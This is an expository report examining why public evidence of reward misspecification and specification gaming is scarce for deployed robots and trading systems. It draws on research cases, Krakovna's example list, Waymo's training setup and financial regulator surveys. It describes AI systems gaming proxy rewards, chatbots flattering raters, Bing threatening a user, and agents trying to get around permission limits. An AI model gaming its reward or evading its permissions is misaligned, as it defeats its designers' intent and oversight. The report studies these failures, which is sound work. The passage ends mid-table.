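# Why there is little public evidence of reward misspecification in deployed robots and trading systems

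## What reward misspecification means in a robot or a trading system

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score that an automated system works to maximise and the result that its designers wanted. The term is used mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score called the reward. The rule that computes this score is easy to write for a board game, where it can simply reward winning, but hard to write for driving across a town or selling a large block of shares, where the designers care about many things and can measure only some of them. They usually use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as distance covered or trading profit.

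A system sometimes finds a way to increase its reward without achieving the result its designers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. They have collected dozens of examples, most from games, simulators and laboratories. There are very few public examples from deployed robots or from algorithms trading real money, and the reason is not obvious.

### A walking robot and a selling agent

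A reinforcement learning problem has a few standard parts. The policy is the rule by which the system picks its next action from the situation it is in. The reward function turns each step (the situation, the action and what follows) into a number. The return is the sum of those numbers over a whole run, such as one drive or one sale. Training adjusts the policy so as to push its expected return as high as the algorithm can get it. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a run τ has the return

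$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where R is the reward function, s the state of the world at each step and a the action.

*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) lists the reward terms for a four-legged robot that learned to walk in simulation and then walked on real ground. The largest positive weight, 10, goes to keeping the legs in the right rhythm. Matching the commanded speed, matching the commanded rate of turn, foot clearance, and the time each foot spends in the air each have a weight of 5. Small penalties discourage joint torque and joint speed, and a penalty with a weight of 10 applies when a joint reaches its speed limit. The weighted terms are added into one number at every time step, and training favors the policy with the highest total over a run. Only the terms for speed and rate of turn come close to what an owner would ask for. The others reflect the designers' idea of a good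 walk or reduce strain on the motors.

The trading example comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025). An agent has to sell a fixed number of lots (units of an asset) in a simulated market before a deadline. At each step it observes the best prices, the volumes on offer, the recent flow of orders, the time left and its own unsold stock. It then chooses how much of that stock to sell at once at the going price, how much to offer at higher prices and how much to hold back. The reward for each step is the cash from the lots sold minus what the same lots would have fetched at the opening bid price, with the difference divided by the total number of lots.

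Suppose the agent starts with five lots and an opening bid of 100. It sells two lots at 100 and earns a reward of zero. If it sells the other three at 101, the reward is (303 − 300) / 5, or 0.6. If it sells them at 98, the reward is −1.2. The rewards for the whole sale add up to the average revenue per lot minus the opening bid. This is a version of implementation shortfall, traders' standard measure for such algorithms.

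### A wrong reward and the behaviour that exposes it

A misspecified reward is a flaw in the design, present from the moment somebody writes the function, whatever the system later does. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three types, with examples from traffic. Designers can include the right goals but weight them badly, for instance by penalising hard acceleration too lightly relative to commuting time. They can choose the wrong measure for the right goal, such as average speed instead of average commuting time. Or they can measure the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into side streets.

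Specification gaming is behaviour that may or may not follow from a misspecified reward. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine wrong rewards for simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-sugar control and for an Atari game, and trained agents on each. Five led to policies that did badly by the true objective. With the other four, the true score did not drop.

One of their traffic cases shows that a flawed reward can cause obvious failures in one system but go unnoticed in another. Simulated cars had to merge onto a busy highway, and the reward was average speed, although the designers wanted short commutes. Policies running on small neural networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Policies on larger networks kept the merging cars stopped on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute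 also got longer because some passengers never arrived. A company that had shipped the small network would have seen ordinary driving and had no reason to re-examine the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses.

Nearly every reward function in use can probably be gamed in principle, which is a mathematical reason not to read too much into the mere presence of a flaw. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and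 Dragan, 2024) describes the result a little differently, saying that the proxy has to be a rescaled copy of the true reward, and concludes that no realistic proxy is unhackable.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose an alternative that explains why such flaws can stay dormant. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks their objective under the behaviour they have in mind. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. The correlation breaks down when optimisation leads the system to behave in ways nobody anticipated, and a product that never behaves in those ways can keep its wrong reward indefinitely.

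A trading agent rewarded only for the lots it sold would have little reason to finish a difficult order. Cheridito and Weiss address this by forcing a sale of whatever is left at the deadline, and *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) allows for a penalty on an unfinished purchase. A trading desk that left out both might not notice the problem during months of calm markets, when orders complete anyway. But *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that a policy with better average shortfall may still be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk.

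### Failures that look similar

In her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Victoria Krakovna reserved the term "specification gaming" for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". People confuse it with at least four other things.

If a faulty line of code makes a trading program send every order twice, that is a software bug rather than reward misspecification, because the objective didn't cause it. The distinction is less clear when the optimiser finds a bug and exploits it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which an error in the simulated physics made possible. They count this as gaming, which is reasonable because the training process selected the sliding for its score.

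A perception error can cause a failure even when the reward function is correct. For example, a delivery robot might drive into a glass door because its sensors register open space. Its reward function may penalize collisions heavily, but the policy chose an action that would have been sensible if the path had been clear.

Lack of skill is harder to rule out, because someone who sees only an agent's bad trades might well blame the reward. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, placed a learning agent in the role of a broker in a simulated market where the best trading rate at every moment is known mathematically. They derived the reward from the broker's actual payoff and checked the derivation numerically, so the reward was right. The agent still traded inaccurately once random client orders entered the simulation. Its network could represent the correct action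 and learned to copy it when the researchers supplied it, but did not learn it from reward alone.

A trade-off that the designers chose can also look like a misspecified reward. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly leaves the seller exposed to market moves. The objective in *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), which follows a classic model by Almgren and Chriss, is the expected cost of the trade plus a measure of risk multiplied by a risk-aversion parameter λ. A high λ makes the algorithm sell quickly at poor prices. Whether those trades point to a wrong reward depends only on whether the traders intended that trade-off or set λ carelessly and hated the outcome.

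### Four conditions for calling something specification gaming

Definitions in the literature vary. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, who work on language models, ask for two things: the developers or users did not intend the action, and it scores highly on an evaluation function. Laidlaw and colleagues add a floor. A merely mediocre result does not count for them; the system has to do worse by the true objective than a baseline policy would have done. For judging a report of something that went wrong in the world, it is useful to spell the test out as four conditions:

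1. An optimising system produced the behaviour.
2. The objective that it optimised is known.
3. The behaviour scores at least as well on that objective as the intended behaviour would have.
4. The designers did not want it.

A much-cited laboratory case, described by Krakovna and colleagues, passes all four tests. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The published reward for the reinforcement learning agent controlling the arm was the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead, which raised the bottom face about as high as stacking would have and was much easier.

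Without the second condition, the case could not be identified as reward misspecification. An onlooker would see an arm knocking a block over, and could blame clumsiness or a bad camera as easily as the reward. People looking at a commercial product from outside are usually in this position. They may have video of the behaviour and advertising that mentions reinforcement learning, and a hasty software update may suggest that the designers did not want what happened, but they can't see the objective because it is in the company's code.

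Without the reward function, nobody can check the third condition either. Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the run that contains the bad behaviour, then the return of the same run altered just enough to remove it. If the run with the bad behaviour has the higher return, there is probably a loophole. This method usually also requires other details, such as when a run ends. Even academics, who have a strong incentive to publish, often leave out some of this information, so there is little reason to expect more from a robot maker or a hedge fund. Of ten papers on autonomous driving that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one fully described its learning problem, and they had to write to the authors for the missing details of the other nine.

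The fourth condition also has a weakness. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective line between the unwanted and the welcome. They place the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol at the welcome end, because it surprised experts and proved pivotal. Whether a strange action is a hack or a discovery depends on what the designers wanted, and often only the designers know what that was.

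### Deployed systems, learned or hand-written

A deployed system is one that works for real users or with real money, outside a test programme. Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells, qualifies. Boston Dynamics' *Reinforcement Learning with Spot* explains that release 4.0 of the robot's software uses reinforcement learning, combined with an older method, for walking. Neither the robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* nor Cheridito and Weiss's agent counts as deployed, because the robot walked on real ground only as an experiment and the agent has traded only in simulated markets. If engineers catch a policy gaming its reward in the simulator and fix the reward before release, that is a near miss rather than a case from deployment.

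The older method in Spot is model predictive control, in which the software repeatedly predicts the robot's future states and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. Engineers write the goals by hand, as objectives and constraints in an optimisation problem. For the learned part, they define "a performance objective", or reward function, according to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*. Both can be misspecified in the same way, because a cost function in planning or control is a reward function with the sign reversed, as Knox and colleagues point out. Their checks for bad rewards apply to both. A route planner that penalises passing close to cyclists too lightly has the same defect as a learned driver trained with too small a penalty for it. An execution algorithm that minimises a hand-written formula for trading cost can also exploit whatever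 the formula leaves out.

The first condition excludes some automation. Cheridito and Weiss compare their agent with a simple schedule, common at banks and hedge funds, that cuts an order into equal slices and offers one at each time step. This schedule can perform terribly in a falling market, but it cannot game a reward because it doesn't search for anything.

### Four explanations for the missing cases

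One possible reason that public cases from deployed robots and trading systems are so rare is that the failure itself is rare. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine bad rewards, and four of them did no visible damage. Designers who are trying to get a reward right should do better than that.

Another possibility is that there are few cases mostly because few deployed systems optimise a reward in a way that could go wrong like this.

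Safeguards may also keep a misspecified reward from causing harm. Robots and trading algorithms often have a safety filter, a separate check that blocks or changes an action before it takes effect, such as a limit on order size. Even if the policy regularly chooses actions that would exploit a flaw in its reward, the filter might stop all of them.

The failures may also happen without outsiders hearing of them, because the company fixes the reward quietly or because the public sees an accident but not the objective behind it. These explanations can all be partly true, and their shares may well differ between a warehouse robot and a trading desk. If the failure is rare, the rewards are mostly good enough, but if filters are stopping the failures, the rewards may be poor, and the failures would appear if the filters were loosened.

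## What the collected examples of specification gaming contain

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since April 2018. Anyone can suggest an addition through an online form, so a well-documented case from a robot maker or a trading firm would have a good chance of being added. A saved copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. None involves a trading system or a commercially deployed robot.

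### Who adds to the list

The list began with about 30 examples, which Krakovna took from other people's collections. Another 20 or so then came in through the form. By April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60, and Hadshar (2023) put the number at over 70 in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*.

Krakovna decides which suggestions fit and leaves out systems that simply did a task badly. When the list had about 50 entries, she estimated that she had spent around ten hours on it in total. Other people had done most of the finding and summarising. She wanted the list to be comprehensive, but ten hours is not enough to search even one industry, so it mostly contains what people happened to notice and pass on.

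She also thought the list had caught on partly because people enjoy reading about AI systems that cheat in unexpected ways. People are therefore probably more likely to send in an example of a racing boat that goes round in circles than one of a trading program that pays slightly too much on every order, even if the program's reward is badly wrong.

Nearly every entry comes from a paper, blog post or video by the people who built the system. They knew its objective, and a research team loses little by publishing a funny failure.

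Entries also disappear from the list. In November 2018 the news site Mind Matters (2018) reprinted several of them, including a self-driving car from 2017 that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. The saved copy of the list no longer includes the car. Readers cannot tell from the one-line description whether it was real or simulated, which matters if they want to use it as evidence about cars on the road.

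### Ten robots and no traders

Ten of the 62 entries involve a robot, counting arms, hands and machines with legs or wheels but not evolved creatures or video-game characters. The spreadsheet has no column for where the behaviour happened, so sorting the entries means relying on their descriptions and the works they cite.

| Entry | What the robot did | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Block moving | Moved the table instead of sliding the block across it | Simulation |
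| Lego stacking | Flipped the red block instead of lifting it | Simulation |
| Minitaur | Dropped the ball it was carrying into a leg joint and wiggled across the floor | Simulation |
| Pancake | Threw the pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground | Simulation |
| Robot hand | Hovered between the camera and the object so that it seemed to grasp it | Simulation |
| Line following robot | Reversed along a straight stretch instead of following the curve | Physical, a Lego kit for teaching |
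| Roomba | Drove backwards | Physical, privately owned |
| Gripper | Hit a box so as to force open its disabled gripper | Unclear |
| Goal classifiers | Moved its arm in a peculiar way that fooled the image classifier scoring it | Unclear |
| Soccer | Vibrated against the ball to touch it as often as possible | Unclear |

A looser definition would bring in a bicycle, a landing aircraft and various walking creatures, but all of those were simulated too.

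The Lego line-follower is the better documented of the two physical robots. Peter Vamplew described it in a 2004 paper on teaching reinforcement learning with Lego robots, and he submitted the entry himself. The robot was rewarded for staying on the track. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, but had no command for reversing. It avoided the curve by alternating left and right turns to back up along a straight section, where staying on the track was easy.

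Two of the unclear entries are doubtful for reasons other than their setting. The gripper case may not be gaming, because the researchers disabled the gripper on purpose and may well have welcomed the arm finding a way to use it anyway. The soccer robot story is secondhand. The list cites a 1999 paper for it, but an older collection by Stuart Armstrong, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, traces it to something that David Andre and Astro Teller, who trained the robot, told the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Andre and Teller had rewarded the robot for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer.

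More than a dozen entries in the list depend on a simulator bug. In one, an evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator recorded them as zero. People sometimes dismiss the whole list because simulators have bugs and the real world does not. Krakovna and colleagues reply that such bugs are one form of a more general problem, in which the designer assumes something false about the system's surroundings. They give the hypothetical example of a traffic optimiser whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

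The robot entries are less open to this objection than the rest of the list. None of the ten descriptions mentions a simulator bug. In most of them the reward left something out, and it could have gone wrong in the same way on a physical machine. Physical surroundings can also add loopholes. In a 2002 experiment on the list, an evolutionary algorithm meant to configure an oscillating circuit instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

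The example on the list closest to finance is a war game. Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, won the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament two years running. It spent part of an imaginary trillion credits on a very large number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves.

Only one entry clearly comes from a product in public use, the video game *Elite Dangerous*. In 2016 its computer-controlled opponents began using extremely powerful weapons. According to the explanation quoted in the list, a networking fault let the program merge the statistics of different weapons. That sounds like an ordinary software bug, because nothing in the entry suggests an optimiser chose the weapons to raise a score.

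### The Roomba that drove backwards

The entry closest to an ordinary household robot involves a Roomba. A Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to the robot vacuum cleaner, hoping it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and penalised contact with the bumpers. According to the owner, the robot started driving backwards, because a Roomba has bumpers only at the front.

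If the story is true, it meets all four conditions for specification gaming. The network was learning from a reward, and the owner knew the objective because they had written it. Driving backwards earned the reward for speed without risking the penalty, and it defeated the purpose of the exercise. The story is easy to believe because it requires only a sensor in the wrong place.

The only evidence for the Roomba anecdote is a tweet, which reached the list through a Tumblr blog. The entry has no video, and the quoted text doesn't say how the owner weighted speed against collisions or how long the training took, so nobody could repeat the experiment from it. The learned driver and its reward were one owner's hobby project, so the anecdote isn't evidence about the software that Roombas are sold with. At most, it shows that a physical robot can find a gap in a carelessly written reward, and the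 Lego line-follower is a better-documented example of that.

### Hadshar's search for real-world cases

While gathering evidence for her review, Rose Hadshar, who was working with the research group AI Impacts, publicly asked for real-world examples of AI systems gaming their specifications. She had noticed that almost all the existing examples came from demonstrations and toy environments.

None of the replies gave an example from a working robot or a trading system. Some were about AI speeding up AI research, another subject she had asked about. One reply copied three items from Krakovna's list, which had evidently grown since the saved copy: the Roomba, with a remark that it perhaps counted as real-world, and two incidents in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened a user or insisted on the wrong date. The person who posted the Bing items admitted not seeing how they related to specification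 gaming. Another commenter suggested that chatbots might flatter people because flattery earns better ratings in training, then added that such a common phenomenon must surely have better examples.

Hadshar still concluded in the review that the evidence for specification gaming is strong. She wrote that most of the clear examples come from toy environments, but that some deployed AI systems have gamed their specifications and caused harm, particularly through bias and misinformation. The figure of over 70 examples is a count of Krakovna's list, and Hadshar's database draws heavily on that list, so the review does not independently confirm it. The review also relies on interviews with six researchers, none of them sceptical of existential risk from AI.

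Other overviews contain a similar mix of examples. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers have seen specification gaming repeatedly, and illustrates it with a racing game, a tic-tac-toe program and simulated robots. Nearly all the recent cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) involve language models, many of them cheating on coding tasks.

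The misinformation cases are less certain examples of specification gaming than the review's summary suggests. A language model that learns to predict the next word often produces falsehoods. It could be doing well on its objective while failing its users, or it may just not know the answer. Hadshar reports that Krakovna, in an interview, called choosing between these readings a matter of judgement.

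Hadshar also argues that a wrong objective could do large-scale damage only if it were subtle enough that people still deployed the system, yet led the system far from what they wanted once it was in use. Most of the behaviour on Krakovna's list would be too obvious to meet the first condition. A delivery robot that drove in circles, for example, would not get past testing. A misspecified reward that reaches a finished product is more likely to produce behaviour that looks normal, so people are unlikely to submit it to a list of clear hacks.

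### An algorithm that mistook cost for sickness

Hadshar's main example of a deployed case fits that description. A healthcare screening system was supposed to identify how sick patients were, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of their care. Sicker people generally need more treatment, which makes cost a tempting proxy for sickness. But because access to healthcare was unequal, less money was spent on Black patients' care. The algorithm therefore rated them as less sick than White patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses.

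Suppose two patients have the same three illnesses, but one costs $8,000 a year to treat and the other, who has trouble getting appointments, costs $5,000. A system that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier. Better training would not help, because the system has made no error by the measure its developers gave it.

Outsiders can establish this case because they know the system's target, which was cost, and can compare its scores with patients' chronic illnesses, a separate measure of what the designers wanted. It also matters that the system rated many people, because each rating might look reasonable on its own, and the flaw appears only in a comparison between groups.

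The health algorithm is not on the saved copy of Krakovna's list, and it may not belong there. It predicted what it was supposed to predict, but the people who chose the target had picked the wrong one. In this report's terms, its objective was very clearly misspecified, but it is a less vivid example of gaming than the Roomba, which found a trick. If robots and trading systems fail in the same way, a search for amusing exploits will miss most of what is wrong with their rewards.

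### What an incident database records

Incident databases start from things that went wrong in the world, so they would seem to be a better place to look. When Hadshar asked for examples, she said that these databases had plenty of real cases but did not connect them to kinds of failure in an easily usable way. Her review cites two of their entries, both about Bing.

One record in the AI Incident Database's *Flagged Incident List*, which holds reports that users have marked for the editors to check, is for a study of 14 years of US Food and Drug Administration data on adverse events in robotic surgery. The record gives details about the publication, namely its title, web address and authors, several dates and a description. Such a record can include a robot's objective only if whoever wrote the original report knew it. Similarly, a newspaper can report the size of a trading loss without knowing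 what the program was maximising.

Sorting failures by cause is hard even for people with far better access to the system. *more examples of goal misgeneralization* discusses a language model that answered when it might have declined. This could be specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation, in which the training rewards were right but the system learned a goal that only happened to agree with them. The proposed test is whether the people who rated the model's answers during training would have preferred a polite refusal. If so, the rewards were right and the model learned the wrong goal from them. If not, it was specification gaming. Applying the test requires the training ratings and some knowledge of the raters, and an editor working from a news story about a warehouse accident has neither. According to the discussion, both parts will get harder as systems become more complicated.

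## Where reward-trained robots and trading systems are in use

A short list of specification gaming cases means little without some idea of how many systems could have produced such cases. An empty record is expected if only a few dozen robots run policies trained on a reward, but needs explaining if many thousands do. The evidence on how many systems are in use consists of a survey of research papers, companies' accounts of their own products, and questionnaires that regulators sent to financial firms, and it falls well short of a count.

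### Six levels of real-world success

Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, reviewed robots that learned by deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with deep neural networks. They graded each paper by the conditions in which its authors had tested their method:

- Level 0: simulation only
- Level 1: limited laboratory conditions
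- Level 2: diverse laboratory conditions
- Level 3: real working conditions, but confined ones
- Level 4: diverse and representative working conditions
- Level 5: commercial products

The grade does not depend on how hard the task is, so a robot that reliably does one simple task outdoors will rank above a robot hand that does an extremely difficult one on a lab bench.

The survey's tables list 149 papers: 41 on locomotion (walking robots and the flight control of small drones), 41 on fixed arms and hands, 30 on navigation, 19 on mobile arms, 12 on robots that interact with people and 7 on groups of robots, with one paper appearing under two headings. None has the grade for a commercial product. The papers are graded from Level 1 to Level 4, except for some work on robots that interact with people, which was tested only in simulation.

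Tang and colleagues mention commercial products but cite company web pages for them. The robots with the best-documented rewards are therefore mostly not the ones customers use.

The 149 papers are also not a fair sample of robotics, because the survey was meant to cover work with some real-world success. Its grades are based only on the experiments that each team chose to report, often a single real-world trial, and by its own account the grading can be subjective.

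### Walking robots, arms and early driving tests

In their survey, Tang and colleagues found the most mature results in four-legged walking. Three companies, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, had reported using reinforcement learning to control their robots, for jobs that include industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. Four-legged robots are fairly stable and easy to simulate, and cheap hardware has also helped. Two-legged robots and drones are more likely to crash after a small control error, and Tang and colleagues rate the work on them as less mature.

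Engineers usually train the policy in a simulator and then run it on the robot with no further learning. According to the survey's tables, 36 of the 41 locomotion papers used this method. If a walking policy earns reward without walking properly, the engineers will probably notice in simulation, long before the robot reaches a customer's factory.

The learned part of these robots also has a narrow role. It typically receives a command, such as a speed and a direction, and works out how to move the legs. It doesn't choose which machine an inspection robot visits. A flaw in the walking reward might cause problems that wouldn't make the news, such as an awkward gait or early motor wear.

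For navigation, most commercial robots still used classical mapping and planning software. Tang and colleagues attribute this to learned systems being less safe, less general and harder to interpret. Robots with classical planners should still be counted among the systems that could go wrong, because a planner's hand-written objective can also be misspecified. But the survey covers only learned systems, so it doesn't show how many of these planners are in use.

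Reward-trained robot arms were less mature than walking robots, and few were deployed outside the laboratory. More than half of the papers on fixed arms involved learning without a simulator. These experiments could in principle produce a physical case of reward gaming, though researchers would usually be there to see it.

The main commercial exception was picking up objects in warehouses. Tang and colleagues point to Ambi Robotics and Covariant, two companies whose picking systems reportedly use similar methods. In the research versions, the software typically compares possible grasps and chooses one, and the arm carries it out without further correction. The system earns a reward if it lifts the object.

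This leaves much less room for a strange strategy than a long series of decisions would. The reward could still be wrong. For example, if it depends only on whether something left the bin, a grasp that picks up two items stuck together earns as much as a correct one. Warehouse staff would notice the wrong parcel, and someone would probably fix the problem without thinking of it as reward misspecification.

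Many industrial picking systems do not meet the definition of reward-trained. They use machine learning to recognise objects and find a good place to grip, and conventional control for the movement. In factory assembly, where tolerances are tight and parts touch each other, Tang and colleagues found some impressive results but no widespread use of reinforcement learning.

Marketing and evidence are hardest to tell apart for humanoid robots. Unitree and Boston Dynamics had shown two-legged robots with more advanced skills than any in the papers, but Tang and colleagues found no public technical reports showing whether the robots used reinforcement learning. A year later, the review *Advancements in humanoid robot dynamics and learning-based locomotion control methods* (2025) still called practical usability a major challenge. A video of a humanoid running is weak evidence that anyone uses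 the robot for work, and no evidence about any reward used to train it.

The survey found reinforcement learning for city driving only in simulation or in strictly confined field tests. One research team trained a car to follow a lane by rewarding the distance it covered before the safety driver stepped in. This reward is a proxy, since a car could raise its score by driving in any way the safety driver tolerated. Another team put a learned cruise control policy on 100 vehicles to smooth traffic and limited its commands with hand-written thresholds.

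That judgement on city driving was probably already becoming outdated when it was published. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2025) repeat it in a shorter version of the paper with the same title, citing a 2021 survey as support.

### Waymo's driver and its critic

The biggest change since then is that Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in American cities, has said it uses reinforcement learning to train its cars. It described its methods in a December 2025 post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, when its cars had driven well over 100 million miles with no human driver. The total had passed 200 million by August 2026, when Waymo published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. This deployment would be Level 5 on Tang and colleagues' scale.

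Waymo's training uses three models. The Driver chooses the car's actions. The Simulator produces artificial traffic that, unlike traffic in a replayed recording, reacts to the car. The Critic evaluates the driving. In what Waymo calls its inner learning loop, the Driver runs in the Simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

There is also an outer loop, which starts from real trips. The Critic flags driving that could have been better, and Waymo generates improved versions of the same events as new training data. Waymo then tests the retrained Driver in simulation, where the Critic checks that the problem is gone. The company's safety process has to approve the new version before it goes on the road.

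The model in Waymo's cars is a smaller one that learned by imitating a much larger model. It has therefore learned partly from rewards, partly from examples and partly by imitation. Its behaviour clearly depends on a reward, but Waymo does not give the proportions, so it would be wrong to describe the car as simply maximising one.

Neither post contains a reward function. The August post lists some of the Critic's criteria: safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth progress through turns and comfortable braking. All four are desirable, but an outsider would need to know how much each one counts when they conflict. If comfortable braking counted for too much, for example, the Driver might learn to slow down slightly less than it should near a pedestrian. Waymo leaves out both this weighting and how the Critic's judgements become the numbers that the Driver is trained on.

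An engineer can read the terms of a hand-written reward and look for gaps, but a learned critic, a neural network that scores driving, may overrate certain manoeuvres for reasons nobody wrote down. Waymo argues that a strong Critic stops the Driver from "grading its own homework", and a separate judge is better than none. But Waymo builds the Driver, the Critic and the Simulator from the same underlying model. If that model has a blind spot, the Driver might make a mistake that the Critic fails to flag, and the Critic might then approve a later version with the same mistake.

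This is possible, but there is no public evidence that it has happened. Waymo has other ways of catching errors, including human experts, feedback from riders, and a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path. It also says that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had. That figure is the company's own, but it at least measures safety, which people want from a driverless car, and it doesn't depend on the Critic's evaluations.

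Outsiders can see Waymo's crashes and recalls, but not the score a particular piece of driving received in training. Anyone looking for specification gaming can therefore learn very little about the objective, even from 200 million miles of driving.

### What financial firms let AI decide

In finance, the best figures come from surveys by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They published the fourth, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in October 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI and 80% had deployed AI agents. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. Most agents recommend an action, and a person decides whether to take it.

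Fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to take high-impact actions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned deployments. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also reports that AI has only a limited role in autonomous trading and execution.

These percentages are based on small numbers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says that most of its detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey, and that the results describe those firms rather than the whole industry. If the 2% has the same base, it amounts to about two firms. The figures also exclude any trading firm that did not take part.

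Counting firms can also hide how concentrated AI use is. The ten respondents with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered highly important. Very independent agents at two large firms could affect a whole market, but they would matter little if the two firms were small.

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that about 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, as The Stack reported. The new survey's 2% is a share of firms, not uses, so the two surveys can't show whether autonomy has gone up or down. In the 2024 survey, about 55% of uses involved at least some automated decision-making, and 24% of those (about 13% of all uses) were semi-autonomous, with people handling the critical or ambiguous decisions.

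A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found far more autonomy. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. Much of the difference from the regulators' 2% probably comes from what counts as autonomy. An agent that sorts incoming emails without asking anyone has some autonomy, but few people would call it broad. The regulators' narrower figure is more useful for studying reward misspecification in trading because it comes with examples of the decisions involved.

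JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater all say that their AI agents may not make trading decisions on their own, according to *AI trong ngành tài chính*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới. The article also quotes Ron Minsky, co-head of technology at the trading firm Jane Street, who described a serious security problem with AI agents that try to get around their permission limits.

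Minsky's remark comes from inside a trading firm and concerns unwanted behaviour by real agents, but it is far from a documented case of reward misspecification. The article does not describe a particular incident or say what objective the agents were pursuing, and it gives no sign that they were placing trades.

Firms may not know the objectives of their own systems either. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that respondents considered highly important. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. A bank that relies on a supplier in this way could see a system behave oddly and know no more about its reward than an outsider does.

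### Forecasts, trained policies and the banks' named agents

None of these percentages measures the share of systems that learned from a reward. Much of what people call AI trading uses a fixed rule to trade on a forecast, rather than a policy learned from a reward.

Suppose a model predicts that a share will rise by 0.3% in the next ten minutes. A trader has written a rule to buy whenever the predicted rise exceeds the cost of trading, here 0.1%, so the program buys. The model learned to make accurate predictions and never received a reward for profit. Its predictions can be badly wrong, but it can't learn that some odd sequence of orders would earn a high score. A policy trained with rewards chooses the orders itself, and it keeps whatever patterns of orders earned high rewards in training.

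The boundary is less clear once a firm tunes the rule. A program that tries thousands of thresholds on past prices and keeps the most profitable one is also an optimiser. Past prices don't react to its orders, just as recorded traffic doesn't react to Waymo's car, so the program may choose a rule whose trades are so large that they would have moved a real market. That rule scores well because simulated profit differs from real profit, even though it looks like an ordinary fixed rule.

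The clearest candidates for trained policies in real markets are execution agents, which decide how to carry out an order that a person has already approved. The two best known are LOXM, which JPMorgan began using for share trading in 2017, and Aiden, which Royal Bank of Canada launched in 2020. Reinforcement learning appears in public descriptions of both. If those descriptions are accurate, trained policies have been handling real orders for years.

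This does not necessarily contradict JPMorgan's rule against AI agents making trading decisions. A client or trader decides to sell a million shares, and the execution agent decides how many to offer in the next few seconds. In 2026, "AI agent" also usually means software built on a language model. A bank could therefore run a learned execution algorithm every day and still report truthfully that none of its agents decides trades. If respondents to the regulators' survey understood the term this way, the 2% figure would exclude learned execution algorithms, which are the systems most relevant here.

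Public knowledge of LOXM and Aiden comes mainly from the banks and from press coverage of their announcements. A bank selling an execution service has good reason to mention an advanced technique, and clients can't easily tell how much the service relies on it. The learned policy might control every order or only adjust the settings of an older algorithm.

The general aim of such a product, such as trading close to the day's average price, is public because clients choose the product by it. The reward function is more specific, and two agents with the same advertised aim could differ in details such as the penalty for an unfinished order.

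The table shows the evidence for each kind of system. The third column covers only the part that learns or the agent, because the whole robot or bank may do much more.

| Domain | Evidence of use | Degree of autonomy | Is the objective public? |
|---|---|---|---|
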